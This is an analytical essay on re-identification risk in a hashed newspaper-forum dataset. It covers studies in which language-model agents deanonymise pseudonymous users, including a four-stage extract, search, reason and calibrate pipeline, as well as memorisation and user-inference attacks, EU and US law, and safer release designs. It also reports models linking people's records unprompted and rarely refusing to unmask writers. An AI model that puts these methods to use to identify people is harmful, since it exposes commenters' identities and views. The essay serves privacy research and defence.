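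An attacker could learn many of those words by matching questions with the public site. The dataset gives each question's creation time and counts of its answers, followers and comments. Someone who uses these to find the same question on Zhihu can compare its title with the coded version and learn which word each number stands for. Those words help to decode other questions, and eventually the private searches. Hao and colleagues are therefore too confident when they write that the details of users and articles can't be inferred from the dataset.

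Giving a word a new number each time it appears would stop both attacks, but a program could then learn nothing from the words. Some tests could be run without the words. Hao's team compared several recommendation methods using only the record of which answers people had clicked. On a smaller sample, always recommending the most popular answers put the right one in the top ten for 1.2% of users, while the best methods did so for 3.1%.

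## Can writers be identified when the text itself is kept?

Language models learn from words, so most training corpora can copy only the half of DerStandard's design that replaces account names with salted hashes, and must keep the text itself. An outsider then doesn't need to invert anything. If a comment is still online, searching for one of its sentences may lead to the page where it appears beside the writer's alias. If the writer has deleted it, anyone can still read it in the file, under the same hash as everything else she wrote.

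Finding the person behind an alias used to mean reading hundreds of comments, noting every mention of a job, a town or a child's school, and then looking for someone who fitted all of them. Language models can now do much of this for a few dollars.

### From an alias to a name

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can identify people from their online posts. They needed people whose identity they could check, since those who use an alias rarely confirm a guess. They first took users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn page in their public profile. They removed the links, names and account handles, then tested whether a language model could match the users to their LinkedIn pages. They also split one person's posts into two halves, treated them as separate accounts and tested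 whether a program could match them.

In the first experiment, an AI agent with web search received an edited summary of each of 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent identified 25% to 52% of people, with a precision of 72% to 90%.

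An agent on the open web is hard to study, because nobody can tell how much of its success is due to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a method that works in four stages on a fixed set of candidates:

1. Extract: a language model reads a user's posts and writes a short profile of jobs, places, interests and habits.
2. Search: an encoder turns every profile into an embedding, and the program shortlists the candidates with the most similar ones.
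3. Reason: a language model compares the shortlisted profiles with the target and picks one or none, and in some tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: the program ranks the matches by confidence and discards those below a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer names and fewer mistakes.

The researchers used this method to search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix attack to lists of employers, cities, schools and programming languages.

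| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Embeddings are good at finding a hundred plausible candidates, but the most similar profile often belongs to someone else. Two nurses from Linz may have nearly identical embeddings, but in the reasoning stage, a model that reads both profiles can detect that one was still at school when the other retired. The reasoning stage therefore helps most when the attacker can tolerate very few wrong matches.

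The 45.1% is imprecise because it represents about 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four or five wrong ones. A few more wrong matches made with high confidence would lower it noticeably. The paper's test of different pool sizes gives 33.0% for the full pool at the same precision. Results are steadier at 90% precision, where recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

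The method did far worse when it had less information. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 people who had posted both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and tried to match the two sets of posts using only opinions about films. At 99% precision, the method found 2.8% of the matches, compared with 0% for the adapted Netflix attack. Nearly half of these people had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts. At 90% precision, the method found 3.1% of those with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

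For a hashed corpus, this matters more than the headline figures, because the hash links each person's comments, which the first stage can then process together.

In a third experiment, the researchers split Reddit accounts by time, with a one-year gap between the halves. The method matched about a third of 5,000 accounts at 99% precision, from a pool of 10,000. This experiment most closely resembles the case of a DerStandard user who closes her account and later returns under a new alias.

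### Why the test profiles were easier than most

Lermen and colleagues warn that the Hacker News profiles they used were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn pages probably don't mind being known, and are likely to have mentioned their employers or projects too. The editing left in institutions, interests and even the names of acquaintances. Tests that split one account in two have a different bias, because the halves resemble each other more than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps separate.

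The recall figures are therefore probably too high for ordinary users. The researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better, because a cautious attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about ordinary people. But precision also depends on how many targets are in the candidate pool at all:

Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

π is the share of targets who are in the pool. TPR is the share of those targets that the method matches correctly, and FMR is the share it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of targets outside the pool that it matches to someone in the pool. If TPR is 50% and the other two rates are 1%, precision is 98% when every target is in the pool but 33% when only one in a hundred is.

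Lermen and colleagues calculate that their method would still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This is their weakest result, because that precision requires the method to give a false name to only about one in a million people without a match, and they tested about 5,000 such people. Even if the method made no mistakes on them, the experiment couldn't rule out a false-match rate as high as six in 10,000, which would put precision under 2%.

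Someone trying to name every commenter on a newspaper forum would face this problem, since many commenters have no public profile to match. The colleague of the woman in Linz would not, because his candidates are people he knows and he already thinks she is probably among the commenters.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI system asked professionals how they use AI at work. Anthropic had removed names and some other details. The interviewer asked the 125 scientists among the participants to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output.

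*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) selected 24 of the scientists' interviews that seemed to discuss published work and had an agent look for the publications. The agent found six of them, at less than $0.50 and about four minutes per attempt. Some were dissertations, which identify the participant because they have one author, whereas a paper with five authors only narrows the choice to five people. Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists, and it proposed names for 11. They judged nine of these correct, a precision of 82%, and the other two wrong because the transcript contradicted the named person's career.

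Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied the same interviews separately in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* and also arrived at six scientists, though they can't tell whether these are the same six. In all three studies, the researchers judged the matches themselves, without confirmation from the participants. They also chose the denominators, which affect the percentages. Nine out of 33 is 27%, but nine out of all 125 scientists is 7%.

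In the largest test, which covered all 1,250 interviews, Wen and Li (2026, *AgentDoxx*) found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This rule removes flukes, but a model can also make the same mistake in all four runs. The average participant would find a rate of 3.4% reassuring, but a stranger could probably still put names to dozens of transcripts. The share may grow as some participants publish work they described in their interviews.

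Interviews about a research project are unusually revealing. Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations in which they had masked names, email addresses and file paths. It identified one person, a member of a group of at most 12 possible users. The agent did better on the AOL search logs of 2006, where the researchers corroborated ten identities from 40 histories. But they had picked those 40 from about 1.6 million for their repeated references to the same places, jobs or unusual interests.

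Li reported the findings to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been told not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That defence is reasonable if participants understood those terms. Li points out that the interviewer had assured the general workforce group that nobody would personally attribute their answers to them. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or doubted their own technical skills.

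Models may also link records of the same person when nobody asks them to. Ko's team gave several models two tables of ten records each, with one person in both, and asked an ordinary business question that required comparing the tables. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 14 to 16 of every 20 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 5. A researcher's model could therefore identify someone even if she honours a request not to identify anyone.

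### Removing names and details from the text

The usual precaution is to run software that finds and masks names, addresses, dates and similar items. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, mention WildChat among the datasets whose creators cite such tools. They tested masking and other methods on 53 Interviewer transcripts that an earlier attack had traced to a person or a small group of co-authors. Three language models with web search then tried to identify the participants again.

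To measure how much useful information each method removed, the team paired facts about each participant's background with findings from the interview, such as their profession with their attitude to AI. They then counted how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover.

| Treatment | Still identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar items | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
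| Asking a language model once to anonymise the text | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier method that rewrites repeatedly | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the team's own method | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Replacing words under strict differential privacy | 0 | 0.0% |

Masking names preserved nearly all the useful information but failed to protect roughly half to three quarters of the transcripts, depending on the attacker. AURA first uses an agent with web search to find details that could identify a person, such as an age, a city or an unusual piece of equipment. It then masks those passages and has a language model write several vaguer replacements. It chooses the version that reveals least about the person, and breaks ties by choosing the one that loses the least information.

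These results are encouraging, but AURA offers no guarantee. The team used three models as attackers, and the number of transcripts identified ranged from none to seven depending on the model. The researchers say that stronger models may find clues that these missed.

The same research group tested masking on invented interviews for which it knew the correct identities. Wen and Li generated 822 of them with a language model, using facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The best agents identified 47% to 48% of these people, who, as with Hacker News, had unusually visible public lives. The researchers then masked the names in 143 transcripts that at least one model had solved, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. A role, a project and a span of years can together identify someone even when there is no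 name for the software to mask.

Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2% while changing less than 1% of the characters. Some models still named the right person, treating contradictions between the details as transcription errors. False details also make a corpus unsuitable for many uses. If the software changed the location of the woman's operation from Linz to Graz, researchers could not use her comment to study waiting times.

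Instructing the models not to identify anyone was a poor substitute for changing the text. When Wen and Li tried it, average accuracy fell to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, that name had already appeared in its search results.

### What the text reveals without a name

A text can reveal personal details about its writer even if nobody learns who she is. Lermen and colleagues describe two studies that show this. Staab and colleagues found that language models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from scattered hints in ordinary posts. Du and colleagues built a system of AI agents that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy.

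The hints need not look personal. Someone who complains about a particular tram line, marking essays at the weekend and her youngest child's driving lessons has roughly revealed her city, job and age. An attentive reader could also work this out, but not for 248,000 accounts. Lermen's team says that models use the same signals as a skilled investigator and mainly reduce the cost.

Masking names does little to prevent such inferences. Hashing the account name makes them easier because the hash links a writer's comments, and the tram, the essays and the driving lessons may come from three comments written years apart. An insurer or a political campaign could use the resulting profile without knowing whose it is, for example to learn what worries teachers in Linz, and could also match it to a name later.

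### Models that recognise a writer

All these attacks search for clues on the web or in a list of candidates. In April 2026, however, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from a 125-word passage of an unpublished draft, without web search. It also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay that she had written 15 years earlier. It failed to identify friends of hers who had published little, though it sometimes named other members of their circle. A much less well-known blogger repeated the test in *claude knows who you are*, and the model named him too.

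These are anecdotes about people who publish a lot, and there were also good reasons to distrust the research. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) criticises earlier studies of whether language models can recognise authors. The texts often contained obvious clues, and some might have been in the models' training data, in which case a model could have remembered the author's name.

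Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) largely answer the second objection in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They used 15,136 reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the text of the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of them from the review alone, with no web access or list of candidates. On 2,000 of the reviews, giving the model a list of possible reviewers raised the figure from 55% to 76%.

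The first objection is partly valid. In a separate set of published journal reviews, the model identified 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and only 17% of those who did not. But few reviews contain such citations, so self-citation can't explain most of the successes.

The researchers also collected new Reddit comments, written too late to be in the models' training data. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of them. The rate depended heavily on how much the user had written in the same forum over the previous year:

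| Posts and comments in the past year | Comments with the right username |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1 to 50 | 13% |
| More than 500 | 69% |

The model's accuracy also varied with the subject. It named the writer of 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Across the recent public texts as a whole, the model's reported confidence helped predict whether it was right. When it reported a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

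This is a direct problem for a hashed corpus, because the hash is meant to hide the username and here a model supplied it from a single comment. The model didn't reverse a hash, so a long secret salt would have made no difference. The hash would even help the attacker by linking comments from the same author. If a model made independent guesses about twenty comments with the same hash, agreement between the guesses would make the answer more reliable.

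Nobody has run this test on DerStandard. Models have probably seen far less of an Austrian newspaper forum than of Reddit, and most of the forum's users write too little to resemble the 69% group. Regular commenters are at greater risk, because anyone can read their comments and aliases on the website and a developer may have collected both.

Rewriting the text only partly protects writers from identification. Desai and colleagues had a language model disguise the style of comments and reviews while keeping their meaning. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying the writers fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit, and from about 41% to 15% on a smaller set of private reviews that several researchers contributed from their own files. The topics people write about remain after rewriting and can still help identify them. The models rarely refused the task, and the two Claude models refused less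 than 2% of requests.

### The trained model as a second release

A model trained on a published corpus is a second release of the data, because anyone who can use the model may be able to recover some of what it learned. The two best-known risks are memorisation, where a model can reproduce a passage from its training data, and extraction, where an attacker makes it do so.

*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) summarises the early research. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues had the language model GPT-2 produce large amounts of text, then used a statistical test to pick out the passages it had copied from its training data. Later studies found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise repeated text. A comment that appears once is therefore at less risk than one that other users quote, or a slogan that someone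 puts at the end of every post.

Hashing the account name doesn't change this, because the text of the comment stays the same. If the woman in Linz signs a comment with her first name or mentions her surgeon, the model still learns from those words. Keeping the hash beside each comment might add another risk. A hash that always appears beside the same person's comments works as a name in training, and a model could learn to associate it with that person's opinions and style.

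Desai's team gave Opus 5.5 only a real username and the name of a forum, and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model to name the writer. It named the intended user for 74 (45%) of the 166 accounts that it both rated as familiar and had recognised from real comments. This suggests that the model had stored a good deal about how these people write, but it doesn't prove that the imitations would fool a human reader.

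Kandpal and colleagues studied a third risk, user inference. The attacker wants to know whether a certain person's writing was in the data that a developer used to fine-tune a model, which means to train an existing model further for a particular purpose. He needs a few samples of her writing, but they don't have to be from the training data. He compares the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to each sample with the probability from a reference model that has not seen her data:

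T = (1/m) × Σ log(p(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ))

Here m is the number of samples, p(xᵢ) is the fine-tuned model's probability for sample xᵢ, and p_ref(xᵢ) is the reference model's. T is 0 if the two models give her new comments the same probability, and log 2, or about 0.69, if the fine-tuned model typically gives them twice the probability that the reference model does. The reference model is necessary because any model would give some sentences, such as "I completely agree", a high probability whoever wrote them.

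The attack can harm people even if it recovers no text. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a chatbot on messages from patients with a rare disease. Anyone who shows that a woman's messages were in the training data learns that she has the disease.

The researchers tested the attack on small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, that they had fine-tuned on Reddit comments, news articles and the Enron emails. It was at times almost perfect. Their theory predicts that people are most exposed if they contribute a large share of the data or write very differently from everyone else, and the experiments supported this. A repeated feature such as an email signature made detection even easier.

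The theory also gives a rough idea of the risk on a large forum. For an idealised model that has learned its data perfectly, the average value of T is always greater than

log α + KL

where α is the person's share of the training data and KL measures how distinctive her writing is. An average DerStandard account wrote 280 of 75.6 million comments, so 1/α is 270,000. The formula guarantees a detectable signal only if her comments are typically at least 270,000 times as likely to come from her as from the rest of the forum. Few people who write short replies about football could reach that, but someone who writes long comments in dialect about one local railway line might. The risk is much higher when a developer fine-tunes a model on a few thousand people.

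User inference doesn't involve the hash either. The attacker starts with a name and some of that person's writing, and uses the model's probabilities to tell whether similar writing was in the data. Hashes can help the developer, though, by showing which comments come from the same person. Developers need this information to limit how much each person contributes and to remove text that one person repeats, and Kandpal's team found that both steps reduce the risk.

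Current models are far larger, and many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities that this test requires. Two results from 2026 nevertheless suggest that these models retain a lot about individual people. Wen and Li found that three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% of their invented interviews from training alone, with web search switched off. In Desai's experiments, Opus 5.5 rated how familiar it was with each Reddit account from the username alone, and this rating was a better predictor of whether it would recognise the user's comments than the user's recent activity was. A model that can name the writer of a comment posted yesterday has almost certainly learned from that writer's earlier comments.

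Hashing usernames before training could help, because a model that has only seen a person's comments under a hash can't learn to connect her style with her alias. But this works only if every copy of the comments in the training data is hashed, and a developer who adds an ordinary collection of web pages may bring the alias back. Once a model has learned the connection, the user can't remove it by deleting her comments from the website, which only keeps them out of future collections.

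## Does the law treat such a release as anonymous?

If the DerStandard dataset is legally anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it. Anyone may keep it forever or train a model on it, and the woman in Linz can't use the GDPR to have her record removed. If it contains personal data, publishing it may still be lawful, because the GDPR allows research on such data. But the publisher then needs a legal basis, generally has to inform people and must answer their requests. Organisations that download the file take on similar duties.

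### The test in EU law

Data are personal if they relate to a person and someone could identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used. That likelihood depends on objective factors such as cost, time and the available technology. Data count as anonymous if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, even if it isn't zero.

The most detailed official reading of this test is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July 2026. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version will replace an opinion from 2014. The draft doesn't bind courts, but it shows how Europe's regulators understand the law. Four of its points matter for a forum:

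- Identifying someone means telling her apart from others so that it is possible to treat her differently. Nobody needs her name. An advertising company that knows a visitor only by a code, but uses it to choose her adverts, has identified her.
- The people who might do this include friends, colleagues, neighbours and investigative journalists.
- A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. One reliable identification can be enough to show that it isn't.
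- A ban in a contract doesn't count as a legal prohibition, and a publisher shouldn't rely on the idea that nobody would want to identify anyone.

The draft also sets three technical criteria: no record has a unique combination of values, nobody can link records with another source, and nobody can infer something specific and meaningful about one person. Data that meet all three are anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

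### Hashes, metadata and embeddings

Applied to each part of the DerStandard dataset, the criteria give quite different results:

| Part of the dataset | Does it single out one account? | Can someone match it with another source? | Can someone learn about one person from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash alone | Yes, but only by a meaningless code | Not while the salt is secret | No |
| Times, articles, replies and votes | Very probably, for active accounts | Yes, with the live website | Yes, such as how she has voted for ten years |
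| Faction label | No, thousands share each label | Not by itself | Yes, her likely politics, once someone has found her row |
| Embedding | Yes, if the comment is distinctive | Yes, for someone who has the text | Possibly, such as the subject of a deleted comment |

The hash is the easiest part to defend. However, the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), another consultation draft, explain that the legal definition of pseudonymisation covers all the data, not just the codes that replace names. A publisher must also consider information that it doesn't control but that others can be expected to find, and the Board gives posts in an online forum as an example.

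Under the same draft, even if the publisher erases its key and all the other additional information it kept, the data become anonymous only if they meet the ordinary conditions for anonymity. If Fraxanet's team deleted the salt, the woman's colleague could still find her row by article and time.

The metadata are harder to defend as anonymous. In its anonymisation draft, the EDPB describes a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog. Similarly, several people may comment on an article in the same minute, but perhaps only one of them replied to a particular comment, and the website shows that person's alias. Whether finding an alias identifies a person is debatable, but it probably can under the EDPB's definition, because other users can treat one alias differently from the rest, and some aliases are real names.

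The comments without an author hash, which come from users who closed their accounts, are closer to anonymous because nothing explicitly links them to each other and the website may no longer show who wrote them.

The first question for an embedding is whether its 896 numbers relate to anyone. The Board considers that information can relate to a person even if it takes some processing to reveal the link. A comment may also relate to several people. If the woman names her surgeon, the comment relates to both of them, and its embedding may too.

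Whether an embedding can identify someone depends on the comment and on what the attacker already has. Short texts are easier to recover, and an attacker who has saved a comment can easily match it to its embedding. The Board doesn't count a method as identifying anyone if it gets one person right but nobody can tell which one. That exception would give embeddings little protection, because an attacker can check a reconstructed comment by embedding it again and comparing the two embeddings.

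### EDPS v SRB

In September 2025 the EU's highest court decided a case about pseudonymised comments. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had arranged the forced sale of Spain's Banco Popular in 2017. It then asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation, and 2,855 people sent 23,822 comments. The SRB passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, each with a random code that only the SRB could link to a name.

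Some participants complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The EDPS, which supervises EU institutions, agreed. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the EDPS's decision, and the EDPS appealed.

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU applied the data protection rules for EU institutions, which courts interpret in the same way as the GDPR. It held that opinions express a person's thinking and therefore relate to their author, and that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the protection nor identify the authors in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other information.

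The SRB still had to inform the people who commented. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), that duty depends on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could do so later. The Court sent the case back to the General Court.

The judgment helps publishers who share data with a few known recipients. DerStandard's dataset is different in almost every respect that mattered:

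| | Comments sent to Deloitte | DerStandard dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see them | A limited number of staff, on a secure server | Anyone |
| Codes | A new random code for each comment | The same hash for all of a user's comments and votes |
| Text | Included | Replaced by embeddings |
| Where the identifying information is | With a few SRB staff | Partly on a public website |

DerStandard's team did more to hide the words, but the SRB did more to hide who wrote them.

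### When the recipient is anyone

The Court had already considered publication in a 2024 case about an EU body's press release, which described a person without naming her. The Court asked whether the release reasonably enabled the public to identify her, especially by combining it with information on the internet. The EDPB concludes that such an assessment must consider at least investigative journalists, who are better at research than most readers.

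Anyone can download an open release, including the colleague, a former partner and others who know an alias. They can all visit the DerStandard website and do the cross-checking that Deloitte had to be unable to do. It also doesn't help much that a particular laboratory has no means of identifying anyone. If it might pass the data to others who have such means, the Court of Justice of the EU treats the data as personal for that transfer and for what those others do with them.

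Regulators may accept more risk when they know who the recipients are. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the European Data Protection Board called Google's click data highly unique but accepted anonymisation backed by contracts. A lawyer thinks this contradicts the Board's guidance. Even if it doesn't, DerStandard's dataset has no such contracts, because anyone can download it under an open licence.

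Whether or not the data are anonymous for recipients, they probably remain personal for the team if it still has the salt or the original pages, because it can then connect hashes to aliases. The comments likewise remained personal data for the SRB. Even if the published file is anonymous, the GDPR applied to making it. The IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, says the law applies to web scraping that involves collecting or storing personal data, and the EDPB says that anonymising personal data is itself processing and needs a legal basis.

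### The Barcelona office's conclusion

The data protection office of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center approved the dataset. Fraxanet and colleagues report that an internal review found the GDPR doesn't apply because the data "have been properly anonymized". Their paper doesn't include the reasoning, but there is a serious case for the review's conclusion.

The legal test considers only the means likely to be used to identify someone. Here the salt is secret, the text is withheld, and matching the whole forum would take a lot of work. Someone who finds an alias may still be unable to tell who is behind it. For many commenters, an attacker would mostly learn what was already on the website. A regulator could reasonably find that the risk to a typical commenter is insignificant. The Board also doesn't expect publishers who found a dataset anonymous under the 2014 opinion to repeat the assessment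 because of the new guidelines, though it recommends periodic checks.

The case against treating the release as anonymous rests on the most exposed commenter rather than the typical one. A colleague who knows one of her comments can easily find her row and see a decade of her votes and perhaps a faction label. Fraxanet and colleagues acknowledge that cross-referencing with the live site might identify people. The GDPR gives political opinions extra protection, so a wrong answer about anonymity would have serious consequences.

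A defender could reply that identifying a commenter would often break data protection law, and that the Court generally disregards illegal means of identification. The EDPB accepts this as a starting point, but makes an exception where there is evidence that nobody effectively monitors or enforces the prohibition. It would be hard to monitor what people do with a file they can download without giving their names.

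The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether the risk is significant when one determined acquaintance could identify a user. The Board's draft suggests that it is, which favours the case against treating the release as anonymous. A court might give more weight to the effort involved and the small number of people likely to try. It would have little direct evidence, since nobody has measured how many DerStandard users can be re-identified.

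### The Digital Omnibus

The definition of personal data may change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission wanted the definition itself to state that information isn't personal for an organisation that can't identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use.

The Council, which represents the national governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The governments want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to a count in *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaigning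 website GDPR-OMNIBUS.

Either version would probably affect data shared under contract more than an open download, since people who download DerStandard's dataset can also visit the website. The package would also put a definition of scientific research into the GDPR for the first time (Wyber 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). That definition could matter more to similar projects because, if forum data are personal, it would help determine who can use the GDPR's special rules for research.

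### Text corpora and trained models

Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* suggests that, under the SRB judgment, some pseudonymised training data may fall outside the GDPR, depending on who holds the means of identifying people. A developer that receives hashed comments with their full text would struggle to rely on this, because language models can now identify some writers from the text for a few dollars. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identification further, which can make data that were once anonymous personal again.

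A trained model needs its own assessment. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the Board took the view that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract those data from it, or obtain them by querying it, is insignificant.

Under the Board's 2026 draft, a model's answer matters if it reveals something about a particular person, but not if it gives only general knowledge about a population. A model trained on the forum might output that patients in Linz often wait months for hip operations, which is general knowledge. But if someone enters the woman's alias and the model outputs that her operation has been postponed three times, it has revealed something about her. For less obvious cases, the Board suggests producing the output with and without her data and checking whether the same conclusion about her is still possible without it. Differential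 privacy uses the same comparison but sets a mathematical limit on the difference.

### The United States

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, defines "anonymous" more strictly. In July 2024 it repeated a warning from 2012 that hashing doesn't make data anonymous, and wrote that data are anonymous only when they "can never be associated back to a person". The FTC is concerned with companies that make misleading promises about privacy, so its statement doesn't determine the status of a Spanish research dataset. It is more relevant to a US company that publishes hashed chatbot conversations and calls them anonymous.

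Two of the FTC's cases involved hashes. In 2015 it brought a case against Nomi, which tracked shoppers through the device numbers that their phones broadcast. Nomi hashed these numbers before storing them, but each phone kept the same hash, so the company could still recognise it. The FTC also alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target adverts. The FTC approved a final order against BetterHelp in July 2023.

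A company that already has the addresses can hash them and look for matches, but DerStandard's secret salt prevents this. The salt doesn't prevent the kind of tracking that happened at Nomi, which was possible because the hash stayed the same. However, DerStandard's hashes can only be used to follow people within the dataset.

Ogletree Deakins, a US law firm, objects that "never" may be an impossible standard. US health privacy law doesn't require zero risk. A hospital can treat records as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifiers and knows of no way to identify patients from the rest, or if a qualified expert finds that the risk is very small. The objection to the FTC's definition is fair, but Nomi's and Facebook's hashing would have failed a more forgiving standard too. Nomi could recognise the same phone again, and Facebook could allegedly match the addresses to its users.

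## What protects better, and at what cost?

A team planning a new release could publish less detail about each account, restrict who gets the data, or publish invented comments that share only general patterns with the real ones.

### Changing what the file contains

Four things matter for a commenter's privacy: whether anyone can tell that she wrote a comment, whether anyone can learn what it said, what it reveals about her, and what remains after she deletes it. Six changes to the DerStandard files would affect these as follows.

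| Change | Who wrote it | What it said | What it reveals about her | After she deletes it | What research loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month instead of exact time | Harder to match with the website | No change | Hides her daily routine | Harder to place the comment | Reactions to events within a month |
| Broad topic instead of article number | Harder to match, if times are coarse too | No change | Hides which articles she read | Harder to place the comment | Comparison with the articles |
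| New pseudonym for each thread | A match exposes one thread | No change | No ten-year profile | Little else leads back to her | Following people over time |
| Vote totals for groups | Removes a strong fingerprint | No change | Hides her own votes | Her votes don't survive separately | Who quarrels with whom |
| No faction labels | No change | No change | Removes a guess at her politics | No label outlives her account | Ready-made labels |
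| Embeddings averaged over many users | No row to match | Hides it in a large group | Shows only what the group discusses | Her share is small | Search and all work on single comments |

Most of these changes give little protection on their own. Removing the article numbers adds almost none if the times stay exact to the second. The forum received a comment about every four seconds, so if comments arrived evenly, 79% would share their second with no other comment on the site. Rounding to the hour would put a comment among about 860 others, and rounding to the month among 630,000.

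The reply threads could still undo this protection. Fraxanet and colleagues count almost 22 million threads, or about 183,000 a month. Three comments can form only two reply patterns, a chain or two answers to the first comment, but ten can form 719 and twenty can form 12.8 million. Some patterns are far more common than others, but a thread of twenty comments will often be the only one with its pattern that month, and anyone can look for the same pattern on the website.

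Individual votes cause a similar problem for monthly pseudonyms, because an attacker could match each month's votes to the website separately and then link the user's pseudonyms across months. Deleting the faction labels is also pointless while the votes remain, because anyone can rerun the published method and get much the same labels.

Giving each commenter a new pseudonym in every thread protects them better. The average thread has 3.4 comments, so someone who identifies one comment usually learns little else about its writer. If the team drew these pseudonyms at random, it would need no salt.

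### Two smaller releases

The current dataset serves every purpose at once, which is why it has to contain so much. Releases for a single purpose could leave out most of it:

| | To study reply networks | To train a topic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| User | Random number, new for each thread | Drop |
| Time | Month, and roughly how long each reply took | Drop |
| Article | One of 25 broad topics | Use it to label the comment, then drop it |
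| Reply links | Keep for common thread shapes | Drop |
| Votes | Drop | Drop |
| Embeddings | Drop | Keep in random order, or publish only averages |
| User statistics and faction labels | Drop | Drop |

With the first version, researchers could study how discussions branch, how quickly people answer and whether they come back to defend what they wrote, but not whether the same two people had been arguing for years. The team could publish full reply links only for reply structures shared by at least, say, 20 threads in a month, and give only the size and depth of other threads. This would cut out most long arguments, which are often the interesting ones.

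In the second version, each row would contain an embedding and a topic. If the woman's colleague embedded her saved comment and found its row, he would learn only the topic of a comment he had already read. This protects much better and loses very little, since a topic classifier doesn't need hashes, votes or times. But a stranger could still reconstruct some short comments, including deleted ones, and these might contain names. The team could reduce this risk by leaving out comments that are no longer on the website.

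Publishing only the average embedding for each topic would hide the text better, but an average isn't always safe. Suppose the team averages the embeddings of 50 comments and the woman later deletes hers. Anyone who has the other 49 texts can embed them, subtract those embeddings from 50 times the average and recover hers exactly.

Adding noise to the average prevents this. If n users each contribute one embedding of length 1, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives the average a noise of length

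√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × √896 / (ε × n)

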